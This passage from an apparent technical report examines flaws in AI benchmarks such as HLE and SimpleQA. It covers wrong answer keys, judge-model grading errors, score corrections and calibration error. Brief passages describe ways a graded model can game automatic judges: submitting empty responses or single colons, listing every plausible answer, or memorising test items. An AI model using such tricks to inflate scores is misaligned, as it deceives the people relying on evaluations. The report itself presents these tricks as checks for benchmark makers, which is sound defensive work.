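According to the abstract of *HLE-Verified*, models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on questions whose problem or answer had been wrong. The results table gives these scores, averaged over five attempts at each question. The last column is an estimate for the questions whose problem and answer stayed the same, assuming that 26% of all questions changed.

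| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
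| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

Every model scored higher on the repaired questions than on the others, and the weaker models scored much higher. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the repaired questions and about 24% on the rest.

An innocent explanation is that HLE's difficulty filter let easy questions through if their answer keys were wrong, and correcting the keys makes those questions easy again. The "other" questions also include the uncertain group, whose remaining errors lower scores.

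The less innocent explanation is that the repairs moved some answer keys towards the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues describe model output as supporting evidence and left the final decisions to experts, but their published prompts give models a substantial part in the work. In one, a model receives the question, the official answer and rationale, and earlier model responses, and is told to give the correct answer. In another, a model is told to choose the best of three proposed repairs or reject them all. A model's fluent solution could sway the experts, as an author's rationale can.

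Both explanations predict the pattern in the table, so the scores can't distinguish between them. New experts could test them by solving a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer. Until then, the overall gain is best treated as an upper estimate. If a tenth of the changed keys were wrongly switched to an answer that all the models give, that alone would raise each model's total by as much as 2.6 points.

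Alibaba also has a commercial interest, since it develops Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the seven models in the table. There is no sign that the repairs favoured this model. It had the fifth-largest gain on the whole exam and the fourth-largest on the changed questions. DeepSeek V3.2, a competitor's model, gained the most on both.

Some of the paper's numbers also need correcting, though this wouldn't change the general result. The abstract mentions eight models, but the table leaves out Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. DeepSeek's overall gain is 11.50 points in the table and 10.79 in the text. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's is 8.20 in the table and 8.92 in the text. The text is probably right about Qwen3-Max-Thinking, because 26% of the model's gain on the changed questions is 8.9. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking also have identical scores before the corrections, 30.00% on the whole exam and 14.20% on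 the changed questions, which may be a copying mistake.

### Finding suspect keys with models

When several models give the same answer and it differs from the key, experts should check that question first, both during filtering and after release. Such agreement is stronger evidence of a problem in short-answer questions than in multiple choice, because short-answer questions have so many possible wrong answers that models rarely give the same one by chance.

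Suppose 15% of 2,500 keys are wrong, and the organisers flag a question whenever at least four of five models agree on an answer that differs from the key. This happens for 40% of the wrong keys and, because the models share a misconception, for 3% of the correct ones. The organisers would flag 150 wrong keys and about 64 correct ones, so 70% of the flags would be justified. Sending those 214 questions to experts would be an efficient use of their time. Automatically replacing the keys with the models' answer would introduce 64 new errors, all of which would raise the models' scores.

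The models' confidence also helps show what kind of fault a question has. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty problem statements, average confidence on those questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model. Low confidence may therefore point to missing information, while high confidence in an answer the models share points to a wrong key. However, even an 11-point difference in an average is too small to identify individual faulty questions reliably.

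Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more elaborate method. Item response theory comes from human testing and estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Their version gives the probability that a model matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d.

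On a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, weak models may still pick the wrong answer it gives by chance, while strong models avoid it. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0. They flag the question if d = 0 fits better, which means that more able models are less likely to match the key.

They applied this to 114 models on seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions in total. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several chatbot replies is best, and the other three are multiple-choice tests, including GPQA Diamond. The table shows how many of the most suspicious questions really had wrong keys:

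| Method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | 98% | 95% |
| Counting how many of the ten best models reject the key | 89% | 91.5% |

In the top 200, the difference is only seven questions. Most benchmark makers could start with the simple count, which takes a few lines of code.

The method also misses many bad questions. About 81% of the 874 questions it flagged were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the more than 18,000 it didn't flag. That means it found roughly 700 bad questions and missed about 550.

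These precision figures need some caution because GPT-5.4 produced the labels used to check the flags, based partly on the judgments of several other strong models. The method looks for questions where strong models reject the key, so using strong models to confirm the result is partly circular. Land and Bikel also assumed that every GPQA key was correct, which if anything makes the precision figures slightly too low.

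They did not test HLE, where the method would probably work less well. The method needs some weak models to match the wrong key, which happens often when a question has two or four options. On a short-answer question, almost no model, weak or strong, will give the same wrong answer as the key, so every model is marked wrong and the question looks the same as a very hard one. In such cases, the models' answers matter more than how many were right.

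All these methods tend to miss wrong keys that match the models' answers. If experts check only flagged questions, nearly every correction raises the models' scores, while wrong keys that inflate those scores stay in place. HLE-Verified mostly avoided this bias because specialists screened every question. A safeguard that needs less expert time is to add some randomly chosen unflagged questions to each review batch.

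Organisers should also keep a record of the wrong answers they replace in the key, because a model that still gives those answers has probably memorised the test. On the chatbot benchmarks, Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel could not tell whether the model had seen the questions in training or its makers had tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

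### HLE-Diamond and HLE Bio/Chem Gold

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, which it credits to the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisers of the original exam. Artificial Analysis calls the set "refined" but does not explain how the two organisations chose the questions.

Keeping only the questions whose answer keys several models had matched would remove most wrong keys, but also most of the hardest questions. Keeping only those that current models fail would keep most of both. The best basis for selection would be having two experts answer each question blind, which would cost about $100,000 for 1,000 questions if each answer took half an hour.

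The scores are weak evidence of how many faulty questions remain. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60% on HLE-Diamond, almost the same as the 60.9% that Anthropic reports for the full exam without tools. Removing faulty questions should have raised its score by several points. The remaining questions may be harder on average, many faulty ones may still be there, or differences between the two testers may hide part of a gain.

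HLE-Diamond's even split between reasoning and knowledge probably gives knowledge more weight than the original exam did, with its emphasis on mathematics. The two leading models in October were equally good at reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

The whole difference between their totals comes from the knowledge questions. Depending on the mix of the two question types, the gap could be anywhere from zero to eight points, so someone choosing a model for mathematics should look at the separate scores for each type.

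HLE Bio/Chem Gold, which FutureHouse released after its audit, has 149 questions, less than half of the 321 text-only biology and chemistry questions in HLE. If the audit's 29% error rate applies to all 321, about 230 had answers that did not conflict with the literature. About 80 of those are missing from the set, presumably because nobody could positively confirm them. That is a reasonable standard for a clean set, but with so few questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of eight points either way. The set can show whether a model is broadly competent in these subjects, but it can't separate two models of similar ability.

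### The highest possible score

Wrong keys limit how high an honest model can score. If w is the share of wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on sound questions and m is how often it happens to match a wrong key, then

score = (1 − w) × a + w × m

If 15% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver that never matches a wrong key scores 85%. If it matches one wrong key in 20, it scores 85.75%. Ambiguous questions lower a perfect solver's score less than wrong keys do, because the solver will sometimes choose the reading the author intended.

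Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% on the exam. If 15% of the answer keys are wrong and the model matched none of them, it answered about 72% of the remaining questions correctly (0.609 ÷ 0.85). The maximum score for correct answers would then be 85%, which leaves the model 24 points to gain instead of the 39 it would have if every key were right.

The HLE-Verified results give another estimate of w. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original key on 20% of the changed questions and the new key on 50%. If it matched an original key only where the change made no difference to the answer, then about 40% of the changes made no difference (0.2 / 0.5). The other 60% affected the score, and those questions make up about 16% of all the text questions (0.6 × 26%). The same calculation with DeepSeek V3.2's scores gives 22%. The ceiling would then be between 78% and 84%, or lower if the uncertain group contains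 many more wrong keys.

A score well above this ceiling could be the result of cheating, or the estimate of w could be too high. The organisers could find out which by checking the model's answers to questions with known wrong keys.

### How much a two-point lead means

The 95% margin of almost two points on an HLE score near 55% corresponds to a standard error of about one point. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points if the models' results are independent. A two-point lead, or 50 questions, is therefore only 1.4 standard errors, and two equally able models would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time.

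Scale Labs ranks one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, which requires a gap of almost four percentage points near the top of the table. The models with the second- to sixth-highest scores, from 46.50% down to 44.32%, therefore share second place.

This rule is stricter than it needs to be, because both models answer the same questions. What matters is how often only one of them is right. Suppose that model A alone is right on 11% of questions and model B alone on 9%. The standard error of A's two-point lead is then

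√(0.20 − 0.02²) ÷ √2,500 ≈ 0.9 points

and the lead would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the figures are 20% and 18%, the standard error is 1.2 points and the same lead is unconvincing. Readers can't do this calculation from a leaderboard that lists only totals.

None of these standard errors accounts for wrong keys, which can affect some models more than others. The corrections in HLE-Verified did not change the order of the seven models, but they cut Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points on the original text questions to 4.9. If testers published every model's result on every question, other researchers could calculate the proper standard error and update old scores whenever a question is removed. With the full responses, they could also update scores when a key changes.

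## Grading short answers automatically

A grader compares a model's response with the answer key. It can reject a right answer, usually because the model wrote it in an unexpected form, or accept a wrong one. "Right" here means equivalent to the key, since a grader can't correct errors in the key. The cheapest graders to run follow fixed rules. More flexible ones recognise more right answers, but their mistakes are harder to predict.

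### Grading by fixed rules

The simplest grader normalises the model's answer and the answer key, for example by deleting spaces and putting everything in lower case, and then checks whether they are identical. It rejects 0.5 when the key is 1/2. Normalising can also erase a difference that matters. A grader that ignores case would accept 5 Mg (megagrams, or tonnes) when the key is 5 mg (milligrams), although the answer is a billion times too large.

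A numerical tolerance deals with rounding. The grader accepts a response x if

|x − k| ≤ r × |k|

where k is the key and r is the tolerance, such as 0.01 for 1%. If the key to the iodine question is 119, in megabecquerels, a grader that compares only the numbers rejects the equivalent 0.119 gigabecquerels. It can also accept wrong answers to counting problems, where being off by one is simply a mistake. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic graders that developers use to train models. They mention one grader that accepts off-by-one answers whenever the key is 10,000 or more.

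A computer algebra program can compare two formulas by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result. It accepts the response if the result is zero. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule-based grader rejecting a correct answer of 45° because the key gave the angle as π/4. Checking for algebraic equality can also accept responses that don't answer the question. If a question asks for the factors of x² − 5x + 6, the key is (x − 2)(x − 3), but the grader also accepts a response that just copies x² − 5x + 6, because the difference is zero.

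Some benchmarks, including FrontierMath and CritPt, ask for a Python function and run it. The grader can reject a correct function that takes too long or returns text instead of a number, and it can accept a wrong one if there are too few test cases. For example, a question might ask for the largest number of regions you can make in a circle by joining n points on its edge with straight lines. For one to five points the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ passes every test up to five. For six points it gives 32, but the right answer is 31. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, models' pass rates fell by up to 19% to 29%.

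Huang and colleagues measured how often three popular rule-based graders for mathematics go wrong. They used responses from one strong model to problems from four mathematics datasets, and later added a general science dataset. Nearly everything the graders accepted was right (98% or more), but they missed many right answers:

| Grader | Right answers accepted, mathematics | Right answers accepted, general science |
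|---|---|---|
| Verl | 78–92% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 86–95% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 88–95% | 47% |

The ranges cover the four mathematics datasets. Verl does worst because it mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. The graders also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are longer and more varied. A benchmark that relied on graders like these would therefore underrate the strongest models most.

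A rule-based grader's settings matter as much as the method. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics graders graded the same rewritten answers, all provably equal to the answer key. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them, and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

HLE's short answers include lists of Hebrew syllables, reaction types and translations as well as numbers, so fixed rules would probably grade them even less accurately than general science answers. Its organisers use a judge model instead. A compromise that uses the model less is to apply the rules first and send only the rejected responses to it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than rules alone, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct.

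### HLE's judge prompt

For the published results, the judge was OpenAI's o3-mini. It received the question, the model's whole response and the answer key. Phan and colleagues print the full prompt, which requires the judge to fill in four fields:

1. **The final answer.** The judge copies it from the response, or writes "None" if the response contains no exact final answer.
2. **The reasoning.** The judge explains whether that answer matches the key, and considers only meaningful differences. It must not try to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.
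3. **The verdict.** The judge answers "yes" if the two match or, for numerical problems, if they are within a small margin of error. It answers "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity.
4. **The confidence.** The judge copies the model's stated confidence, which the organisers use to measure calibration.

Extracting the answer first protects against accepting a long response that mentions the right value but settles on a different one, or a response that contains no answer at all. Judge models can make the second mistake often. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers submitted single symbols, such as a colon, and empty openings such as "Thought process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of these, GPT-4o 15% and o1 6%. Requiring the judge to write "None" first should make it less likely to accept such responses, although nobody seems to have tested HLE's prompt this way.

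Telling the judge not to solve the problem keeps it from replacing the answer key with its own answer. With the key, a judge can grade questions it couldn't solve. When Chandak and colleagues withheld the key, more than 80% of the errors made by even strong judges, such as DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini, were wrong answers marked correct.

In those published results, o3-mini graded its own responses and had the highest score, but the self-grading probably made little difference. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that models favour their own answers when grading against a key. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded its own answers to a science benchmark, and GPT-5.5 then regraded 1,111 of them. The two judges disagreed on one response, which GPT-5.5 graded more leniently.

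### Two formulas for one answer

Phan and colleagues give an example of a judgment that string matching would get wrong. The key is

cos(π/n) ÷ [2(1 + cos(π/n))]

and the model's answer is

cot(π/n) ÷ [2 cot(π/2n)]

Write x for π/n, so that π/2n is x/2. By definition,

cot x = cos x ÷ sin x

and a standard half-angle identity gives

cot(x/2) = (1 + cos x) ÷ sin x

Dividing the first by twice the second gives

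(cos x ÷ sin x) × sin x ÷ [2(1 + cos x)] = cos x ÷ [2(1 + cos x)]

because sin x cancels. This is the key, so the judge answers "yes".

A quick way to check such a result is to substitute numbers. With n = 3, the key and the model's answer both give 1/6, but so does the much simpler formula 1/(2n), so one value is not enough. With n = 4, the key and the model's answer both give about 0.207, while 1/(2n) gives 0.125.

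The example also shows that comparing answers can involve some problem solving, since the judge had to apply an identity correctly. For harder answers, such as two descriptions of the same group in algebra, showing that they match can be a research problem. A weak judge would probably reject many correct answers of that kind.

### What counts as a small margin

The prompt doesn't specify the size of the "small margin of error", whether it applies to whole numbers, or how to grade questions that require a certain precision. Suppose a model answers 120 to the iodine question, whose key is 119. A judge following the prompt could accept this because it is within 1%, or reject it because the question requires the nearest whole number. In a counting problem with the key 5,040, an answer of 5,041 is wrong even though it is off by only 0.02%.

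Scale AI wants other testers to document which judge model and prompt they used. On its leaderboard page, Phan and colleagues warn that different judges and prompts could produce small differences on edge cases, such as how much precision is acceptable. If two judges disagree on 25 of a model's responses to HLE, or 1% of the questions, the model's score could change by up to one percentage point. Without the prompt, nobody else could tell that change from a real difference between models.

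The effect can be larger in other formats. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test in which models had up to 20 turns to solve some of HLE's mathematics questions. When only the judge changed, Gemini 3 Flash's score ranged from 59.6% to 69.2%, though the model stayed ahead of the two others with every judge. The choice of judge also changed how many questions the models asked before they solved a problem, so grading alone may not explain the range.

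The best fix is for the question writer, who knows whether 120 is good enough, to put the tolerance in the answer key so that the judge doesn't have to guess.

### SimpleQA's three grades

HLE's judge gives "I don't know" the same grade as a wrong answer, while SimpleQA grades the two separately. Wei and colleagues illustrate SimpleQA's grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (the correct answer is Wout Weghorst).

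| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response contains the whole key and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | The response contradicts the key, even tentatively | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | The response leaves out some or all of the key but does not contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

A model therefore can't score by listing several names and hoping that one is right. Wei and colleagues combine the grades into an F-score. If c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses, then

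F = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

A wrong answer adds twice as much to the F-score's denominator as an abstention, so whether the grader marks a response "incorrect" or "not attempted" can greatly affect the score of a model that often abstains. On the later SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, which gave it an F-score of 28.3. If the grader had marked all its abstentions as incorrect, the score would have been 19.2.

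Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 from each grade, in what they call an informal check, and disagreed with the grader on two. The grader still had a weakness: it required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the key, so the tolerance depended on how precisely the key was written. With a key of "120k", the grader accepted both 115k and 124k, but with a key of 8,282 it marked 8,333 wrong, although the difference is only 0.6%.

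Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, revised both the questions and the grading. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000 in several steps:

- They kept only one question per source page, and removed near-duplicates. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded.
- They dropped 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict how AI companies may use them.
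- They balanced the topics and the types of answer, since a third of the original answers were dates.
- They corrected or removed questions whose sources disagreed.
- They removed questions that three leading models all answered correctly, to make up for the cleaned set being easier.

To find weaknesses in the grading, they had the judge grade the same responses ten times with its output set to be more random, then read the ones whose grades varied most. These included approximate numbers, right answers with extra information, and vague refusals. This method takes little work and shows where a grading prompt is unclear.

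Their main change was to add an acceptable range to each numerical key. Counts up to 50 usually have to be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and quantities above 10,000 by about 5%. For example, the key 8,282 became "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". Regrading the same answers to the same 1,073 questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4, equivalent to about 20 more correct answers.

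Some of the ranges are generous. One question asks for "the exact number of visitors" to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was more than two million. The original grader rejected an answer that was off by only 46, which seems harsh, but the new range would allow an answer that is off by 100,000. That seems inconsistent with the word "exact", and rewording the question would have been better.

Haas and colleagues also changed the rule for hedging. If a response mentions several candidates but finally commits to one, the grader judges that one. A response that never commits counts as not attempted, the same as "I don't know", which seems fair. The original prompt marked such a response incorrect.

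Google researchers made the revised benchmark, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on it. It also came first on the original under the same grader, so the revision did not create its lead. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the models used to select the hard questions. Only GPT-4o and the two Claude 4 models had statistically significant drops in score, as one would expect from a difficulty filter.

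### How often judges get it wrong

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare judge models with people or with strict rules. Huang and colleagues had two people check 1,000 of GPT-4o's judgments. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge model with people on legal questions. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark based on South Korea's university entrance exam, has many whole-number answers, so a program could check GPT-5's verdicts. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compares two open-weight judge models with strict string matching.

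| Study | Judge | Compared with | Responses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Two people | 1,000 | κ = 0.93 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Not named | People | Not stated | 88.3% |
| *KCSAT-ML* | GPT-5 | Fixed rules | 70,431 | 99.3% |
| *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* | gpt-oss-120b | String matching | 1,770 | 96.6% |
| *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* | Gemma-4-31B | String matching | 1,770 | 95.9% |

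Cohen's kappa (κ) is agreement corrected for chance, much like Scott's π, so 0.93 is very high.

In the search-agent study, most of the disagreements arose because the string matcher could not parse some answers' formatting, such as a bolded answer line. On the 1,515 responses it could parse, both judges agreed with it 98.2% of the time.

The *KCSAT-ML* result is for the easiest kind of answer to grade. The program found a final answer in only 74% of the responses with whole-number keys, and the study did not test the judge on the rest, which are probably harder to grade. GPT-5 accepted 351 responses that the rules rejected, and rejected only 132 that the rules accepted. That looks like a slight lean towards accepting, unless the rules were wrong in many of those cases. *KCSAT-ML* nevertheless concludes that GPT-5 does not lean either way.

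An overall agreement rate can hide a large bias in a benchmark score. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge and the human raters split as follows:

| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge only 62.1%. The judge often rejected answers that were consistent with the key but less specific. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same weakness in graders that rely only on a reference answer, which can reject correct answers that are less specific than the key or that give only some of several possible answers.

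Other judges make far more mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on 500 competition mathematics problems in which a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based grader accepted none of the wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A good judge that is given the answer key probably misgrades a few per cent of short answers, but the rate depends on the judge, the prompt and the subject. None of these studies measures how often o3-mini makes mistakes when it grades answers to HLE's own questions using HLE's prompt, which readers of HLE's leaderboard need to know.

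Adding judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judge models together were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Correcting a score for judge error

Let θ be a model's true accuracy, s the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and a the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The observed accuracy q is then

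q = sθ + a(1 − θ)

With s = 0.95 and a = 0.03, the formula gives:

| True accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | 2.85% | 7.6% |
| 40% | 38.0% | 1.8% | 39.8% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 0.3% | 85.8% |

The judge scores weak models too high and strong models too low. When a model answers 40% of questions correctly, the wrong answers the judge accepts and the correct answers it rejects almost cancel out. When a model answers only 5% correctly, more than a third of the answers the judge accepts are wrong, because nearly all the answers it grades are wrong.

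Solving for θ gives the corrected score, with the same formula that corrects an audit for its reviewers' mistakes:

θ = (q − a) ÷ (s − a)

With these error rates, Claude Fable 5.1's 60.9% on HLE would be corrected to 62.9%. The correction would be much larger relative to the low scores of early 2025, and it would make GPT-4o's 2.7% slightly negative, which is impossible. Apart from chance, an observed score can't be lower than a, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, so a must have been no more than about 3% for GPT-4o. Even if a was only 1%, more than a third of the GPT-4o answers marked correct were wrong.

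Estimating s and a requires people to grade a random sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Then

s = right answers the judge accepted ÷ all right answers

a = wrong answers the judge accepted ÷ all wrong answers

For *Beyond Case Law*, s is 61.2 ÷ 72.0, or 85%, and a is 0.9 ÷ 28.0, or about 3%. Another model with an observed accuracy of 50% under this judge would have a corrected accuracy of about 57%.

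A sample that takes equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses, as Wei and colleagues' did for SimpleQA's grades, needs an extra step. Suppose that a judge accepts 1,000 of 2,500 responses. People check 100 of the accepted responses and find that 3 are wrong, then check 100 of the rejected ones and find that 4 are right. Scaled up, that is 970 right answers among the 1,000 accepted and 60 among the 1,500 rejected:

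s = 970 ÷ 1,030 ≈ 94%

a = 30 ÷ 1,470 ≈ 2%

The model's corrected accuracy is 1,030 ÷ 2,500, or 41.2%.

The estimates of s and a add uncertainty of their own. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected score:

[q(1 − q) ÷ M + θ²s(1 − s) ÷ n₁ + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a) ÷ n₀] ÷ (s − a)²

M is the number of responses the judge grades, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the hand-graded sample. Suppose the judge grades 2,500 responses, s is 0.95, a is 0.03, and the true accuracy is 40%. A hand-graded sample of 250 responses would contain about 100 right answers and 150 wrong ones. The 95% margin of the corrected score is then ±3.3 points, compared with ±1.9 for a judge that makes no mistakes. Having the judge grade more responses would reduce only the first term.

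The judge is still worth using here, because without one people would have to grade about 840 responses to get the same margin. This saving depends on a large gap between s and a. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, apparently without the key. The judge reduced the number of human grades needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, even under favourable assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time, because GPT-5.5 answered that share of the questions correctly.

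The formula also assumes that s and a are the same for every model, which may not be true. *U-MATH* (2024), a university mathematics benchmark with a separate test for judges, reports that judges were more accurate on solutions from Llama models than on those from Qwen models. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, but one writes its answers in a less common form, so that s is 0.90 for that model and 0.95 for the other. With a = 0.03, their observed scores are 55.2% and 58.2%. This three-point gap comes entirely from grading, and a larger exam would make it look more certain.

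### Checks to run before trusting a judge

A benchmark maker can do most of the following in a few days, and the first two take only an hour or so:

1. **Test it on answers with known grades.** Rewrite some keys in other forms, such as fractions as decimals, and see whether the judge accepts them. Then change a sign, a unit or the last digit of a whole number, and see whether it rejects them.
2. **Try to fool it.** Submit an empty response, a single colon, an opening with no answer, and a list of every plausible answer. If the judge accepts more than the odd one, change the prompt or the judge.
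3. **Grade a random sample by hand.** Use a few hundred responses from several models, strong and weak, and hide both the model's name and the judge's verdict. Estimate s and a separately for each model, and for numbers, formulas and text.
4. **Grade the same responses several times.** Read the ones whose grades change, as Haas and colleagues did, and rewrite the prompt or the key where it is unclear.
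5. **Compare it with fixed rules and with a second judge.** Send the disagreements to a person.
6. **Publish everything needed to grade again.** That means the exact version of the judge, its settings, the full prompt, the tolerance for each numerical key, and every response with its verdict. Companies withdraw old models, so an open-weight judge is the safer choice for a benchmark that people will use for years.

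## Measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A model that is wrong half the time can still be useful if people can tell from its stated confidence which answers to distrust. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) therefore collects a confidence score with every answer and reports a calibration error beside each model's accuracy.

### Collecting the confidence scores

HLE's standard prompt tells the model to give an explanation, an answer, and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Phan and colleagues took this setup from SimpleQA. If a response contains no score, the judge model records it as 100%.

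That default heavily penalizes a model for declining to answer. The judge marks "I don't know" as wrong, so without a confidence score it counts as a mistake made with complete certainty. In one test, Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked 9% of the questions. If a model declined that share without giving a confidence score, and its confidence perfectly matched its accuracy on the rest, its calibration error would be about 30% (√0.09, by the formula below). It would be fairer to leave these responses out and report how many there were.

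A model's measured calibration error also depends on the wording of the prompt. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried two prompts on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems that leading models almost always solve. With HLE's usual wording, o3's average confidence was 84% and its calibration error was 24%. When the prompt also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, its average confidence rose to 90% and the error fell to 9%, while accuracy hardly changed. This happened even though o3 did not give the explanation.

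A tester can measure a model's confidence without asking for it by putting the same question to the model many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. This frequency was better calibrated than stated confidence on SimpleQA, but Han and colleagues point out that measuring it takes about 100 times as much computation, which is impractical for long reasoning problems. A tester with access to the model's internals can instead use the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, but many companies don't offer that access.

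### The formula and its bins

The calibration error compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers, called bins, that have similar confidence scores:

calibration error = √[Σ (n_b ÷ N) × (acc_b − conf_b)²]

The sum runs over all bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf_b is the bin's average confidence. The measure's full name is root mean square (RMS) calibration error. Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps between accuracy and confidence, so the result is at least as large as the average gap and usually larger.

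HLE's evaluation code has a setting called beta, which is set to 100. This is almost certainly the number of answers in each bin, although Zhai and colleagues, who used the same code for HLE-Verified, call it a "smoothing parameter". HLE's organisers credit the code to *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on image recognition. Two earlier papers led by Dan Hendrycks use the same measure. *AugMix* (2019) describes bins of 100 predictions, and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes bins of about 100. *AssertBench* (2025), a test of whether models stand by their judgments, prints a function with the same name as HLE's, in which beta is the bin size and is set to 50.

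On this reading, the program sorts a model's 2,500 answers by confidence and splits them into 25 bins of 100. Other researchers divide the confidence scale into equal widths, such as 0% to 10%, which can leave some bins nearly empty. Bins of 100 avoid that, but chance still affects their accuracy. If a model's true accuracy at 50% confidence is 50%, its measured accuracy in a bin of 100 will typically be off by about five points. Even a perfectly calibrated model can therefore have a measured error of around 5%, and a difference between 3% and 5% means very little.

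In *PixMix*, confidence is the probability that an image classifier assigns to its chosen label. The paper's training method reduced an ordinary classifier's calibration error from 31.2% to 8.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. A chatbot writes its confidence as text, and the number does not have to match any probability inside the model.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions, with these results:

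| Answers | Stated confidence | Right | Gap | Share × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384 |
| 300 | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.459, and its square root is 0.68, so the calibration error is 68%. The model's average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 15%, a gap of 63 points. The calibration error is five points higher than that because squaring gives larger gaps more weight.

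A second model could also be right 15% of the time but report 15% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error would be zero, or about 3.6% with chance variation in bins of 100. A user would know how often it is wrong overall but not which answers to check. *AugMix* makes the same point about a classifier that picks labels at random and gives them all roughly equal probability.

A model can easily get a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on HLE with a calibration error of 89%. If it had stated 3% confidence in every answer, the error would have been about 2%.

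### The Brier score and a test of ranking

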